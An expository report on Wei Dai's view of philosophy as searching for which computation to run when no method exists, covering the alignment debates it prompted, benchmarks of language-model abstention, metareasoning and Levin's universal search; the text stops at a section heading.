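# Philosophy as the search for which computation to run when confused

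## What the proposal says and where it comes from

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning good. Academic philosophers have long studied it, but since about 2010 a few writers on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, or ought to want) have taken it up because they would like to understand philosophy well enough to have a machine do it. The most persistent is Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency systems. Dai describes philosophy as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. In computational terms, someone with such a question does not yet know what to compute, and philosophical reasoning is the process of finding out. This report calls that claim the proposal.

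### Questions with a procedure and questions without one

A child who has learned long division can divide 7,406 by 23 without knowing why the method works. The child works out how many times 23 goes into 74, writes down 3, subtracts 69, brings down the next digit, and continues in the same way until there are no digits left, reaching the answer 322. Long division is a procedure, or a computation (the two words mean the same thing here), which is a sequence of steps definite enough to carry out without having to judge what to do next.

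*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (Dai, 2019) uses the example of whether our moral concern should extend to insects. Somebody could start by counting neurons, looking for behaviour that resembles pain, working out what a favourite moral theory implies, or asking a thousand people how they feel about stepping on ants. Any of these could become a workable procedure. We know how to count neurons, for example, but there is no agreed reason to treat the count as an answer to the question.

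"Confusion" here means having a question but no accepted method for answering it. A child halfway through a division problem is unsure of the answer but has a method, so she isn't confused. A man who has never doubted that insects don't matter is sure of his answer, but he is still confused if he has no accepted way of reaching it. Confusion in this sense may or may not come with the feeling that the word ordinarily describes. Noticing it is a separate skill, which Dai connects with distributional shift, a change that gives a learner inputs unlike those it trained on. More computing power doesn't resolve confusion, because a faster machine would finish the division sooner but wouldn't help with the question about insects until somebody decided what to run on it.

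In a working form of the proposal, doing philosophy means taking a question with no accepted method and looking for both a computation and a reason to accept its output as the answer.

The most important part of the proposal, by far, is the requirement of a reason to trust the computation. Suppose the insect question has a correct answer, yes or no. Then a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" is right, and picking between them at random works half the time, so finding a computation with the correct output is no achievement. We also need a reason to trust one program over the other. For long division we have an excellent one, because there is a proof that the method works and anyone can multiply 322 by 23 to check the answer. Philosophers will usually have to settle for weaker reasons, and the proposal is hard to assess in large part because it is unclear how much weaker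 they will be.

The word "accepted" also complicates the proposal, because a community can accept bad methods, as astrologers did for telling fortunes. If acceptance alone ended confusion, a community could end its confusion by agreeing on nonsense. Whether that counts against the proposal depends on what the proposal is for.

### Description, standard, specification

One can read the proposal as a description of what philosophers do. History and practice are then the evidence, and the astrologers are a fair example of people who stopped being confused for bad reasons. This reading is open to ordinary counterexamples, and readers of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* immediately supplied some. One commenter denied that philosophers are any good at answering questions. He said they ask questions, and split manageable pieces off the big ones for some science to work on.

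One can also read the proposal as a standard for doing philosophy well. A philosopher who keeps adding arguments without asking what would settle the question falls short of that standard, but finding many such philosophers doesn't refute it. The astrologers fail on this reading, because the reason for accepting the output has to be a good one. Dai seems to want the proposal to be both a description and a standard. Asked in the comments what it would mean to solve metaphilosophy, he replied that he meant an understanding of what we are really doing, or should be doing, when we do philosophy, comparable to what we now know about doing mathematics or science. What we are doing and what we should be doing may differ, because an accurate account of how people reason about insects could show that they reason badly.

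On the most demanding reading, the proposal is a specification for building a machine that does philosophy. A person can try to follow the advice to "find a reason to accept its output", but a programmer would need to specify what counts as a reason and how to search for one. People can be competent at something long before anyone can specify it. A commenter on the 2019 post gave the example of walking, which is easy for humans and hard to program into a robot. Dai answered that humans already have the equivalent of walking, in that they do philosophy, only very slowly. That is a fair reply if the question is whether the ability exists, but it doesn't help a programmer specify it. *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy and Wisdom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sketches a formal version of one algorithm, which its author believes lets humans come up with new conceptual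 schemes. Dai's own closest attempt at a specification is a three-part model, in which a reasoner proposes ideas, evaluates them, and updates a hidden state that changes how it does both. He offers it mainly to show why machine learning would have trouble copying the process.

These readings are worth separating because evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. For example, the proposal might accurately describe most good philosophy without giving an engineer anything to build.

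### From 2010 to 2019

*Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (Dai, 2010), a short post on the forum LessWrong, is where the alignment part of this history starts. Dai argued that to build Friendly AI, the term then used for an AI whose goals are good for humanity, we must either solve most of the outstanding problems of philosophy or solve metaphilosophy, and do it within decades. By metaphilosophy he meant questions about what philosophy is, how we practise it and how we should program an AI to do it. He was not optimistic about either route, but metaphilosophy seemed to him slightly easier, or at least less studied.

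Most of the post is about why humans are any good at philosophy at all. Dai's evidence that they are comes from probability and decision theory. People began with no concept of probability, went on to study gambles and expected value, and eventually arrived at subjective probability, Bayesian updating (the rule for revising probabilities on new evidence), and a "universal prior", which gives some starting probability to every hypothesis that a computer could express. Some then came to suspect that even this was wrong or incomplete. It is not obvious why evolution would have equipped foragers to do any of this.

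Dai compared this with an imaginary agent that starts with the universal prior, updates by Bayes' rule, and always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value weighted by probability. The agent could be extremely intelligent, but Dai argued that if the universal prior is wrong, the agent can never find that out. In the terms used above, it can be unsure about anything its hypotheses cover, but it cannot be confused, because its designer chose its method for every question in advance. Dai thinks the prior and the updating rule probably are flawed. A reader may disagree and still accept the example, which requires only that the agent would have no way to notice a flaw if there were one.

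Dai offered three guesses about why humans can do philosophy when the maximiser can't: nearly all minds can and the maximiser is a rare exception, evolution produced the ability by accident while selecting for something else, or humans were lucky. He did not know how to tell which is right. The answer matters for the specification reading because AI builders may get the ability without extra work if nearly all minds have it, but shouldn't count on getting it if humans were lucky.

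The description of philosophy by its lack of method appeared in a reader's comment on the same post. The commenter observed that a philosophical issue becomes mathematics or science once it gets a definitive answer, so philosophy is roughly the study of confusing questions. Others were less impressed. One asked how many productive fields had left philosophy in the past 30, 100 or 150 years. People suggested psychology and mathematical logic, then decision theory, and argued a lot about the dates. Another commenter preferred to define philosophy as any academic study not otherwise classified, and concluded that most general statements about it are silly.

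That last remark is a serious problem for the proposal. If philosophy is just a collection of leftover questions, they may have nothing in common except that nobody has dealt with them yet. In that case there would be no single activity for a theory to describe, and Dai's later work depends on there being one.

Nine years later, in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he listed what he called interrelated ways of looking at philosophy. He described it as what we do with confusing questions, the ability to generalise under distributional shift, slow but general-purpose problem solving, and solving problems about methods. He also said that it has a "high computational complexity class" and that it is interminable debate. Finally, he compared it to a kind of machine described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which can keep revising its output and never signals that it has finished.

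Two items on the list matter most for the proposal. Dai says he started from the one about confusing questions. In his wording, philosophy is for questions that "we don't have any *other* established methodology for answering" (emphasis added). The word "other" implies that philosophy is itself a methodology, the one people fall back on, which is where Dai disagrees with the leftovers view. His argument for a common method is that philosophy may be fully general and that we seem to have no reason to think it isn't, which is weak support for such a large claim. He can, however, point to the variety of questions on which people have made some progress without an established method.

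The other item follows from how slow philosophy is. People who spend their whole lives on a philosophical problem seldom become very confident in an answer, and some problems have lasted for thousands of years. Dai therefore advises using philosophy to find faster tools rather than to answer single questions. He thinks people have done this in the past, using philosophy to work out scientific method instead of individual scientific questions, logic instead of individual mathematical problems, and decision theory instead of individual decisions. The last step is to use philosophy to work out philosophy itself.

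A little arithmetic shows when this pays. Suppose there are *n* questions of some kind and philosophy needs time *P* for each. If finding a method takes time *M*, and the method then settles each question in time *c*, going after the method is quicker whenever

*M* + *nc* < *nP*.

If there are many questions and the method is quick to apply, even centuries spent finding it (*M*) are worthwhile. This holds only if the questions share a method and somebody can find it. Both turned out to be true for arithmetic, but nobody has estimated *M* for the whole of philosophy or proved that it is finite.

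A sceptical commenter raised the same doubt, asking why the meta level should be easier here when we would not expect much of someone who turned to meta-mathematics because he could not understand mathematics. The historical record only partly supports Dai. Karl Popper published his account of scientific method in the 1930s, some two and a half centuries after Newton's mechanics, so at least some philosophy of science described a method that scientists already had. Francis Bacon, who wrote before Newton, fits Dai's story better. If practice usually comes before theory, as in Popper's case, we should expect a theory of philosophical method only after a good deal of successful philosophy.

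Dai does not discuss what to compute in any of the passages above. He comes closest in the comments on the 2019 post, in reply to someone who suspected that knowing which computation answers a philosophical question already requires doing much of the philosophy (the regress objection). Dai thought it quite possible that a general class of problems is easier to understand than a hard problem Y within it, and that this would let us "find a computation X that would solve Y". His analogy was handing a difficult decision that we hardly understand to an AI programmed with a good decision theory. The working form above is a reconstruction from remarks like this one and from the description of philosophy by its lack of method. It requires a reason to accept the output in order to exclude a program that just prints "yes".

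A commenter on Dai's 2023 post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* doubted that there is a subject here, calling the concept "hopelessly broad" because thinking hard enough about any problem leads to it. He has a point about the word, but the working form is narrower because it leaves out every hard problem whose method is already known, however long the method takes to run.

### Why alignment writers care

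Dai opens the 2019 post with the motive for the proposal, which is that a powerful AI, or a civilisation of humans and AIs, would probably cause "astronomical (or beyond astronomical) waste" if it acted on wrong philosophical ideas. It would lose most of the good that the future could hold. The insect question suggests how. A civilisation that is mistaken about which beings matter could flourish indefinitely by its own standards, without a visible failure, such as a bridge collapse caused by bad physics, to make anyone investigate. An AI that acts quickly and on a large scale could build the mistake into everything.

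Another, nearer danger is that people could be talked out of their values. In the comments to *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai (2019) hopes that a solution to metaphilosophy would protect them by letting an AI tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai adds that a defence against AI persuasion may need such a solution, which could take at least several decades, judging by comparable fields such as meta-ethics and the philosophy of mathematics. Those fields are also unfinished, so the comparison gives something like a lower bound.

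The strongest challenge to the motive came from Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, who debated it with Dai under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. Shah placed his hopes in corrigible AI, which stays open to correction by its overseers. He asked why overseers who care about getting philosophy right couldn't work on metaphilosophy later, with the AI's help. Dai replied that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so if people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, the AI will probably not help much either, at least compared with how much it speeds up technology. Shah saw no argument for that. He guessed that the gap between technology and philosophy might even shrink, because humans are only just capable of philosophical progress and so leave more room for improvement, though he called his intuitions on this fragile and probably wrong. Neither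 man had evidence, and they disagreed mainly about whether AI will become good at philosophy as it gains other skills. The question was still open in June 2026, when Forethought, a research organisation, interviewed Dai for its podcast on topics including whether the wisdom of leading AIs must lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science.

William_S, another participant in the 2019 debate, asked how much philosophy a good future needs. Perhaps getting everything right is impossibly hard, but getting enough right for a pretty good future is not. Dai granted a significant chance that we could "just get lucky" in this way, but thought it unwise to rely on it. This possibility seems to weaken the claim that we are doomed without metaphilosophy, which Dai does not quite make, but it leaves a decent case for having somebody work on metaphilosophy.

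A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* said that, other things equal, he preferred an AI incapable of philosophy, because he feared that one capable of it might reach a completely alien conclusion, such as that insects matter more than humans. The fear is natural, but an AI that cannot do philosophy will still act on some answer to the insect question, even if it is only the one its makers happened to leave in it.

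Dai does not expect anyone to solve metaphilosophy before somebody builds an artificial general intelligence. He told the same commenters that he sees the work as a small chance of a large benefit. He also thinks somebody has to work on the problem, if only to produce evidence that it is hard, because he does not know how else to persuade people to accept sacrifices such as stopping technological progress. He added that he did not expect the evidence to persuade many of them.

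## Recognising that no known procedure applies

People don't look for a new method until they notice that the old ones don't fit. A poor fit is easy to miss because the method often still produces an answer. For example, someone can count an ant's neurons and get a number whether or not neurons have anything to do with moral concern.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Dai uses distributional shift to explain how people recognise that no known procedure applies. Distributional shift occurs when a learner meets inputs unlike those it trained on. A program trained to sort photographs into cats and dogs will label a photograph of a tractor "cat" or "dog", because it has no other outputs. Dai thinks machine learning systems "extrapolate in an essentially random way". In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he claims that people can sometimes do better, by noticing that an input is strange and feeling confused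 "instead of just confidently using their existing training". He thinks this is most obvious in unfamiliar ethical cases, such as whether reinforcement learning algorithms (programs that learn from rewards) deserve moral concern.

Calling these predictions "random" is probably too strong. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) presents evidence that a network's predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs get further from the training data. That constant is close to the best guess the network could make without using the input. If 70% of the training photographs showed cats, the network would give the tractor something like a 70% chance of being a cat. It might give an ordinary cat 99%, so a programmer could set an alarm to go off whenever confidence drops. The pattern doesn't always hold, and the network does nothing about its low confidence unless somebody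 adds the alarm.

A bigger problem is that an unfamiliar input is not the same as a missing method. Hardly anybody has ever divided 48,207,113 by 9,641, but long division can do it. A language model will have been trained on thousands of discussions of whether we have free will, yet there is still no accepted method for answering that question. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs could therefore go off for the division but not for the question about free will.

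Dai could reply that the origin of our concepts matters, not which sentences we have read. We learn to talk about choice from cases like picking a sandwich, and then apply the word to the physics of brains. That is fair, but it means the shift is much harder to detect, because the question's wording doesn't reveal it.

### The Bayesian account

One reader of the 2019 post thought a Bayesian agent could approximate what Dai was describing. The agent starts with a wide prior, spreading its initial belief over many possibilities. It is "confused" when new evidence makes its posterior (its updated belief) more spread out. The reader added that evolution would have favoured such a feeling because it prompts the agent to explore more and rely less on what it has already learned. His example was a coin that comes up heads 1,000 times in a row and then comes up tails.

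Suppose the agent begins by treating every chance of heads between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *h* heads and *t* tails, its posterior is a beta distribution, a standard curve with two parameters, here *a* = *h* + 1 and *b* = *t* + 1. The mean and standard deviation are

mean = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

standard deviation = √( *ab* / ((*a* + *b*)² (*a* + *b* + 1)) ).

After 1,000 heads, *a* is 1,001 and *b* is 1, so the mean is 0.9990 and the standard deviation is 0.0010. The tail raises *b* to 2, which gives a mean of 0.9980 and a standard deviation of 0.0014. The agent's best estimate has hardly moved, but its uncertainty has grown by about 41%.

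This account gives a precise, easily programmed measure of when an agent is confused and by how much, but the coin-flipper always has a method. It is less sure of a number than it was before the tail, but it can still estimate that number by flipping again and applying the same rule. It can even calculate in advance that another 414 heads in a row would bring the standard deviation back to where it was before the tail.

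The spread can also shrink while the agent's method is failing. Suppose the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails for 1,000 flips. The agent assumes that every flip has the same fixed chance of heads, so it grows steadily surer that the chance is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.016 at the end. It would then accept an even bet on the next flip, even though the pattern makes the result predictable. Another commenter's suggestion does better here. He thought confusion comes from looking for ways to compress what we see. When a distribution seems complicated, we suspect that we have run two variables together and try to separate them. Separating the odd flips from the even ones leaves one set that is all heads and another that is all tails. An agent could watch for this sort of misfit, and a Bayesian could get much the same benefit by including patterns in the prior.

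Neither remedy helps answer the philosophical question of whether a coin really has a chance of heads or whether probability is only somebody's degree of belief. Both views predict the same flips, so Bayes' rule doesn't change the agent's opinion about them. The posterior never spreads out, so by this account the agent is not confused.

### Four states that look alike

A person who says "I don't know" could be in any of several situations. The football question in the table is from the title of *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026).

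| State | Example | What would help | Possible signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of the answer | Is this coin fair? | More evidence | A spread-out posterior, or different answers on repeated attempts |
| Short of computing time | What are the prime factors of this 1,000-digit number? | A faster machine, or patience | A procedure still running when the time is up |
| Facing an ambiguous question | Who is the richest club in the championship? | Asking what the questioner meant | Readings that give different answers, or a procedure with an input missing |
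| Having no method | Do insects deserve moral concern? | Finding a method | Methods that disagree, with no accepted way to choose between them |

A missing input is often easy to find. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The procedure is to multiply 5 mg by the dog's weight in kilograms, but the owner hasn't stated the weight.

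Having no method is much harder to detect, because it is a fact about everything the system might try. After ten failed attempts, an eleventh might still work. Disagreement between methods is probably the best sign, but ambiguous questions produce disagreement too. The system can tell the two cases apart by asking the questioner what she means. Once she explains that she meant annual revenue in the second tier of English football, the question about the richest club takes an hour's research, but clarifying the question about insects brings the system no closer to a procedure. Some questions fall in between, because the questioner has framed them badly and doesn't know what she means.

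Sometimes there is no sign that the known procedures don't apply. If all of a person's methods give the same wrong answer, he can't detect the problem by comparing their answers or by checking their running time or inputs.

### What language models do with questions they can't answer

Researchers have mostly measured whether models abstain, that is, decline to give a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 prompts, and tested 20 models on them. The questions on which a model should abstain include ones with unknown answers, false premises, outdated facts or missing context, as well as subjective or unclear ones. The researchers made ordinary science and mathematics problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. A separate language model judged whether each response counted as abstaining, and its verdicts matched human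 annotations 88% of the time.

Model size made almost no difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. Training models to reason at length before answering made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and they often invented the missing facts. When one of them was allowed to reason for longer, it answered more of the answerable problems correctly, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

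Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question came in two versions, one with the correct option and one with a wrong option in its place, and both let the model abstain. A model that recognises when every answer is wrong should abstain much more on the second version. On average, the eight models abstained only 5.05 percentage points more. The only statistically significant changes were in ChatGPT Astra, whose abstention rate rose from 63.0% to 74.1%, and Claude Fable 5.1, whose rate rose from 36.1% to 46.9%. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra hardly ever abstained on either version.

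Many of the models probably couldn't answer the questions even with the correct option listed, so the results may not show that they can't tell when it is missing. Terra nearly always picked an option, but it was right only about half the time when the correct one was there. For a model that can't identify the finding, abstaining is reasonable whether or not the correct option is listed. No expert checked the questions, either. The experiment is much more informative about how models behave when they are unsure than about missing methods, since the source paper contains the answer in every case.

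The *AbstentionBench* result that seems most relevant to philosophy is encouraging. Models did well on questions whose answers nobody knows, and were close to perfect on one small set of them. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution, based on two other collections of such questions. One of them, SelfAware, includes "Did we invent math or discover it?" In either collection, a simple classifier that looks only at which words a question contains could pick out the unanswerable questions with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The answerable questions came from trivia datasets and the compilers had written the unanswerable ones separately, so the two kinds are worded differently, and a model can do well on such a test by recognising the wording typical of deep questions.

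Kamiński and colleagues also trained simple classifiers called probes on the internal activity of six models. The probes still scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on SelfAware after the part of that activity predictable from word choice was removed, so the activity reflects something besides vocabulary. It is unresolved whether this signal is specific to questions that nobody can answer. There is better evidence for a signal of missing information. A probe trained on one set of incomplete mathematics problems could detect incomplete problems in another with scores of 0.77 to 0.97, even though one of the sets consists of pairs of almost identical problems on which the word classifier failed completely.

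### Noticing and then carrying on

A model may register that something is wrong and answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found expressions of doubt in the reasoning of models that went on to give definite answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models could recognise internally whether a problem was solvable but failed to say so. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, but carried on regardless.

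Kamiński and colleagues used the internal signal by attaching a probe that made the model ask a clarifying question whenever the probe detected that a conversation had left something out. The probe triggered questions at the right moments far more often than chance, but it did not reliably improve the final answers, mostly because of how the models used the clarifications. Training has worked better. Tsvilodub and colleagues penalised reasoning that continued after the model had settled whether anything was missing, which improved abstention by 14.7% on average and made the reasoning 44% shorter. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also reports gains from dedicated training, and finds that without it, larger models and stronger reasoners are not consistently better at handling unanswerable questions.

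The first step in the proposal therefore requires the reasoner both to recognise that a method is missing and to stop using the one that doesn't fit. People also fail at this. For example, someone who half suspects that neuron counts don't answer the question may still finish the paper about them.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also ran a limited test of Dai's claim about people. They asked volunteers to mark school mathematics and common-sense questions as "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable", and analysed the responses of the 83 who passed an attention check. These volunteers recognised unanswerable questions well above chance, though less accurately than answerable ones, and every reasoning model in the comparison did worse. But the researchers had first shown them examples of both kinds, then asked directly whether each question was answerable, so the volunteers did not have to notice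 a problem unprompted.

When nobody prompts them, people often fail to notice that a question is unclear. Huang and colleagues used a language model to look for questions with no single clear reading in several widely used question-answering datasets, and it flagged between 16% and more than 50% of the questions. The exact figures depend on how good the classifier is, but the people who compiled those datasets had let many such questions through. This is consistent with Dai's claim, which was only that humans "sometimes" notice.

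### Telling the states apart

In the experiment closest to the table above, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Beyond "I Don't Know"*) gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions and told them to either answer or reply with one of two labels. "Data Uncertain" meant the question was ambiguous or lacked information, and "Model Uncertain" meant it was well defined but too hard for the model. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a model scores well if it correctly labels most of the relevant cases without mislabelling the others.

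Models were generally better at identifying flawed questions than at recognising their own limits. On questions that required a lot of knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for flawed questions and 29.0 for its own limits. On mathematics, the ordinary version of a large Qwen3 model scored 84.8 at recognising its limits, while the version trained to reason at length scored 0.0, although it got slightly more answers right. Ren and colleagues suspect that such training leads a model to treat every problem as solvable, and so to attribute its failures to flaws in the question, as philosophers sometimes do.

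However, two labels cannot separate four states. "Model Uncertain" covers both being unsure and running out of computing time. "Data Uncertain" covers ambiguity, but some questions with this label came from SelfAware, the collection with the question about inventing mathematics. A model that recognised that it understood such a question but had no method for answering it would have to call the question defective to be marked correct.

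### Who decides that a question has no answer?

All these tests rely on somebody knowing in advance which questions to mark as unanswerable. That is easy if the researcher has deleted a number from a word problem. Kirichenko and colleagues treat a question as open if it has no documented answer that people commonly agree on, which works only where people have already noticed that they lack one. If everybody writing a test were like the man who has never doubted that insects don't matter, they would mark the insect question as answerable, with the answer "no", and a model that hesitated would lose a point.

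This gap is serious because Dai worries most about confusions that nobody has noticed. Researchers could partly address it by training a model only on text from before people recognised a particular confusion, then testing whether the model hesitates where people later did. None of the studies above attempts this.

The scoring is also wrong for philosophy. The judge in *AbstentionBench* accepts a balanced survey of several perspectives as abstaining, and counts a direct answer without caveats as a failure to abstain. So on a disputed moral question, a model gets full marks for repeating that opinions differ and none for finding a good argument and stating its conclusion plainly. For Dai, confusion should start an inquiry, but the benchmark measures only whether the model abstains.

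Training has a related difficulty. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, rewarded a model with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and an amount *c* in between for saying "I don't know". An attempt that succeeds with probability *p* earns *p* on average, so the model should give up whenever *p* is less than *c*. Ordinary training on this reward often went wrong, and could end with a model that always gave up. The researchers instead maximised

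(1 − *c*) log *P*(correct) + *c* log *P*(not wrong),

which falls without limit as the chance of a correct answer approaches zero, and so keeps pushing the model to try. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, and correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

In one example, the model gives up on finding the side length of a hexagon because it never finds a workable approach. To the model, this resembles a problem with no known method, but the problem has a standard solution, which gives 80. The model could learn when to give up because a program compared each attempt with an answer key. The insect question has no answer key, so there is no record of successes from which to learn *p*. A model trained on mathematics might also become more cautious about questions involving insects, but nobody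 could check whether it was cautious about the right ones.

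## Choosing what to compute when results can be checked

A reasoner who notices that no known procedure applies still has to find a new one. Computer scientists have worked out in some detail how a machine could do this, as long as someone has already defined success. The theories closest to a formal version of the proposal are metareasoning, which is reasoning about which reasoning steps are worth the time and computation they take, and universal search, in which a machine runs all possible programs until one produces an answer that passes a test.

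### What a computation is worth

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out the standard theory of metareasoning in 1991. In their theory, a computation has no value of its own. It is worth doing only if it is likely to improve the reasoner's choice of action by enough to cover its cost:

value of a computation = expected utility of the best action after it − expected utility of the best action now − cost.

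Suppose option A pays $10, and option B pays either $0 or $16 with equal chance. B pays $8 on average, so someone who has to choose now should take A. But suppose she can first run a computation that costs $1 and reveals what B pays. Half the time she would find that B pays $16 and take it, and the other half she would take A for $10. That averages $13, which is $3 more than she would get by taking A right away. After subtracting the $1 cost, she gains $2 on average, so she should run the computation.

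She should do it at any cost below 3. But if B paid either 0 or 9, the computation would be a waste even at a very low cost, because she would take A whatever she learned. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a chapter on the theory, lists both reasons not to compute: the time is worth more than the gain, or the result can't make a difference. Much of philosophy can't make a difference in this sense. For example, whether numbers exist doesn't affect how much tax anyone owes, so a strict follower of the theory would leave that question alone. The insect question is different because the answer could change which pesticides we use.

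*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the theory to the reasoning of AI models. It gives the stopping rule, which few philosophers follow: stop thinking and act when no computation has a positive value.

The theory adapts an idea from economics. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) draws on Ronald Howard's work on how much a person gains by reducing her uncertainty. Howard was concerned with information from outside, and metareasoning applies his idea to what a reasoner learns by thinking. Researchers on the Protos project developed a similar measure, the "expected value of computation", and used it in a high-stakes medical domain, as they report in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*. Medicine suits the theory well because a patient may die if the doctor thinks for too long. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), on AI agents that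 operate a computer through its screen, similarly weighs benefits against drawbacks when reasoning, using tools, gathering evidence and checking results. Some of these steps require action as well as thought, because an agent may have to click on something to find out what it does.

### The cost of choosing well

Choosing the best computation itself takes computation, often more than the original problem, so someone who insisted on thinking for exactly the right amount of time would use up all her time deciding how long to think. Ten computations can be run in 3,628,800 different orders, and a good reasoner would also use each result to decide what to do next. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, Russell and Wefald themselves noted that choosing computations optimally is intractable.

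Practical systems therefore often look only one step ahead, which researchers call myopic metareasoning. They estimate what each single computation would add, do the best one, and then estimate again. This can beat planning without any metareasoning, but it can miss computations that are only worth doing together. Suppose A pays 10, B pays 16 if two hidden coins match and 0 if they differ, and looking at each coin costs 1. After looking at one coin, the chance of a match is still a half, so B is still worth 8 and the look has a net value of −1. Looking at both coins raises the expected payoff from 10 to 13 and costs 2, for a net gain of 1. A myopic reasoner evaluates each look separately, so it takes A without looking at either coin.

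Like the coins, a piece of philosophical work is probably often useful only in combination with others. A new distinction may not settle any question until somebody else, perhaps decades later, finds the argument that depends on it.

### What the designer has to supply

*Learning to select computations* (2017) formulates the theory as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing actions in sequence. The designer must specify the reasoner's possible beliefs, the computations available to it, how each computation changes its beliefs, and a reward that combines the benefits and drawbacks of computing. This is manageable for a chess program, because each computation looks further along a line of play and updates the estimate of who is winning, and success means winning the game.

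We could also list computations for the insect question, starting with counting neurons and looking for behaviour that resembles pain. But the designer would have to say how much a given number of neurons should raise or lower the reasoner's belief that insects matter, and there is no accepted rule for that. Specifying the reward is no easier, because a designer who wants the reasoner to make the world go well has to decide whether an insect's suffering makes it go worse.

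Somebody could reply that the formula works well enough with rough probabilities. Suppose B is worth 16 if a certain philosophical claim is true and 0 if it is false, and the reasoner thinks the chances are even. She expects an afternoon of argument to leave her either 70% or 30% sure that the claim is true, which would make B worth 11.2 or 4.8. She would take B in the first case and A, which is worth 10, in the second. Her average would be 10.6, so the afternoon is worth 0.6, not counting the time and effort it takes.

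The formula also assumes that she moves to 70% more often when the claim is true than when it is false. A skilled speaker might be able to move her just as far in either direction, whether or not the claim was true, and she would still calculate that listening to him was worth 0.6. The formula is useful only to a reasoner whose changes of mind are already reliable, and a theory of philosophy would have to explain what makes them reliable.

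### Running every program

Leonid Levin's universal search, published in 1973, needs no list of computations because it tries all of them. Schmidhuber, who has built several methods on Levin's, describes it as an asymptotically fastest way to solve a single task ("asymptotically" means ignoring fixed multiples of the running time). He also notes that Levin credited Leonard Adleman with similar ideas.

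Levin's method runs the programs in phases and gives shorter ones more time. Running them one after another would fail because the first program that never stops would hold up the rest, and they can't all get equal time because there are infinitely many. In phase *k*, the machine runs every program of length *l* up to *k* bits for 2^(*k* − *l*) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 5-bit program gets 32 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. Each new phase doubles a program's steps. Whenever a program prints an answer, the machine passes it to a checker, a reliable test of whether the answer is correct, and the search stops when an answer passes.

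Programmers can choose a code in which no program is the beginning of another. The programs' shares of the time then add up to no more than the whole, so phase *k* takes at most 2^*k* steps and all the phases up to *k* take fewer than 2^(*k* + 1). For example, a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, including the time to check its answer, gets 1,024 steps in phase 30. The search therefore succeeds by the end of that phase, within about 2 billion steps in total. The table shows how long the search takes to find longer programs that also need 1,000 steps.

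| Length of program | Phase in which it finishes | Steps in all, at most about | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 30 | 2 × 10⁹ | 2 seconds |
| 40 bits | 50 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 26 days |
| 100 bits | 110 | 3 × 10³³ | Six million times the age of the universe |

A hundred bits is about 13 characters of ordinary text, and most useful programs are longer than that.

In general, if a program of length *l* solves the problem in *t* steps, the search takes fewer than 2^(*l* + 2) × *t* steps. The multiplier depends on the length of the program, not the size of the problem. Universal search is therefore as fast as any other method up to a constant factor, but that factor is almost always too large for the method to be practical.

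Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, considers whether the search time could grow polynomially with program length (like its square or cube, say) instead of exponentially. This seems unlikely. For any puzzle, one of the programs simply prints the solution. That program is about as long as the solution and finishes almost immediately. If the search time grew only polynomially with program length, the machine would find this program quickly, and so could quickly solve every puzzle whose solutions we can quickly check. That would mean P = NP, which most computer scientists have long doubted.

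Programs that just print an answer do no harm in universal search. The proposal excludes them by requiring a reason to accept the output, but in universal search a reliable checker supplies that reason, since any answer that passes is correct however the program produced it.

The checker has to be very accurate, though. By phase 30, the machine may have started as many as a billion programs. If 1% of them printed wrong answers, there would be ten million wrong answers to check. A checker that passed one in a million of these would pass about ten, and the search would stop at the first. Marking a student's homework requires far less accuracy, because the student hasn't tried millions of answers.

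For the insect question, the programs that print "yes" and "no" are both very short, so the machine would run them almost at once. It would then need a checker to choose between them, and running the machine doesn't bring us any closer to having one.

### A machine that replaces its own method

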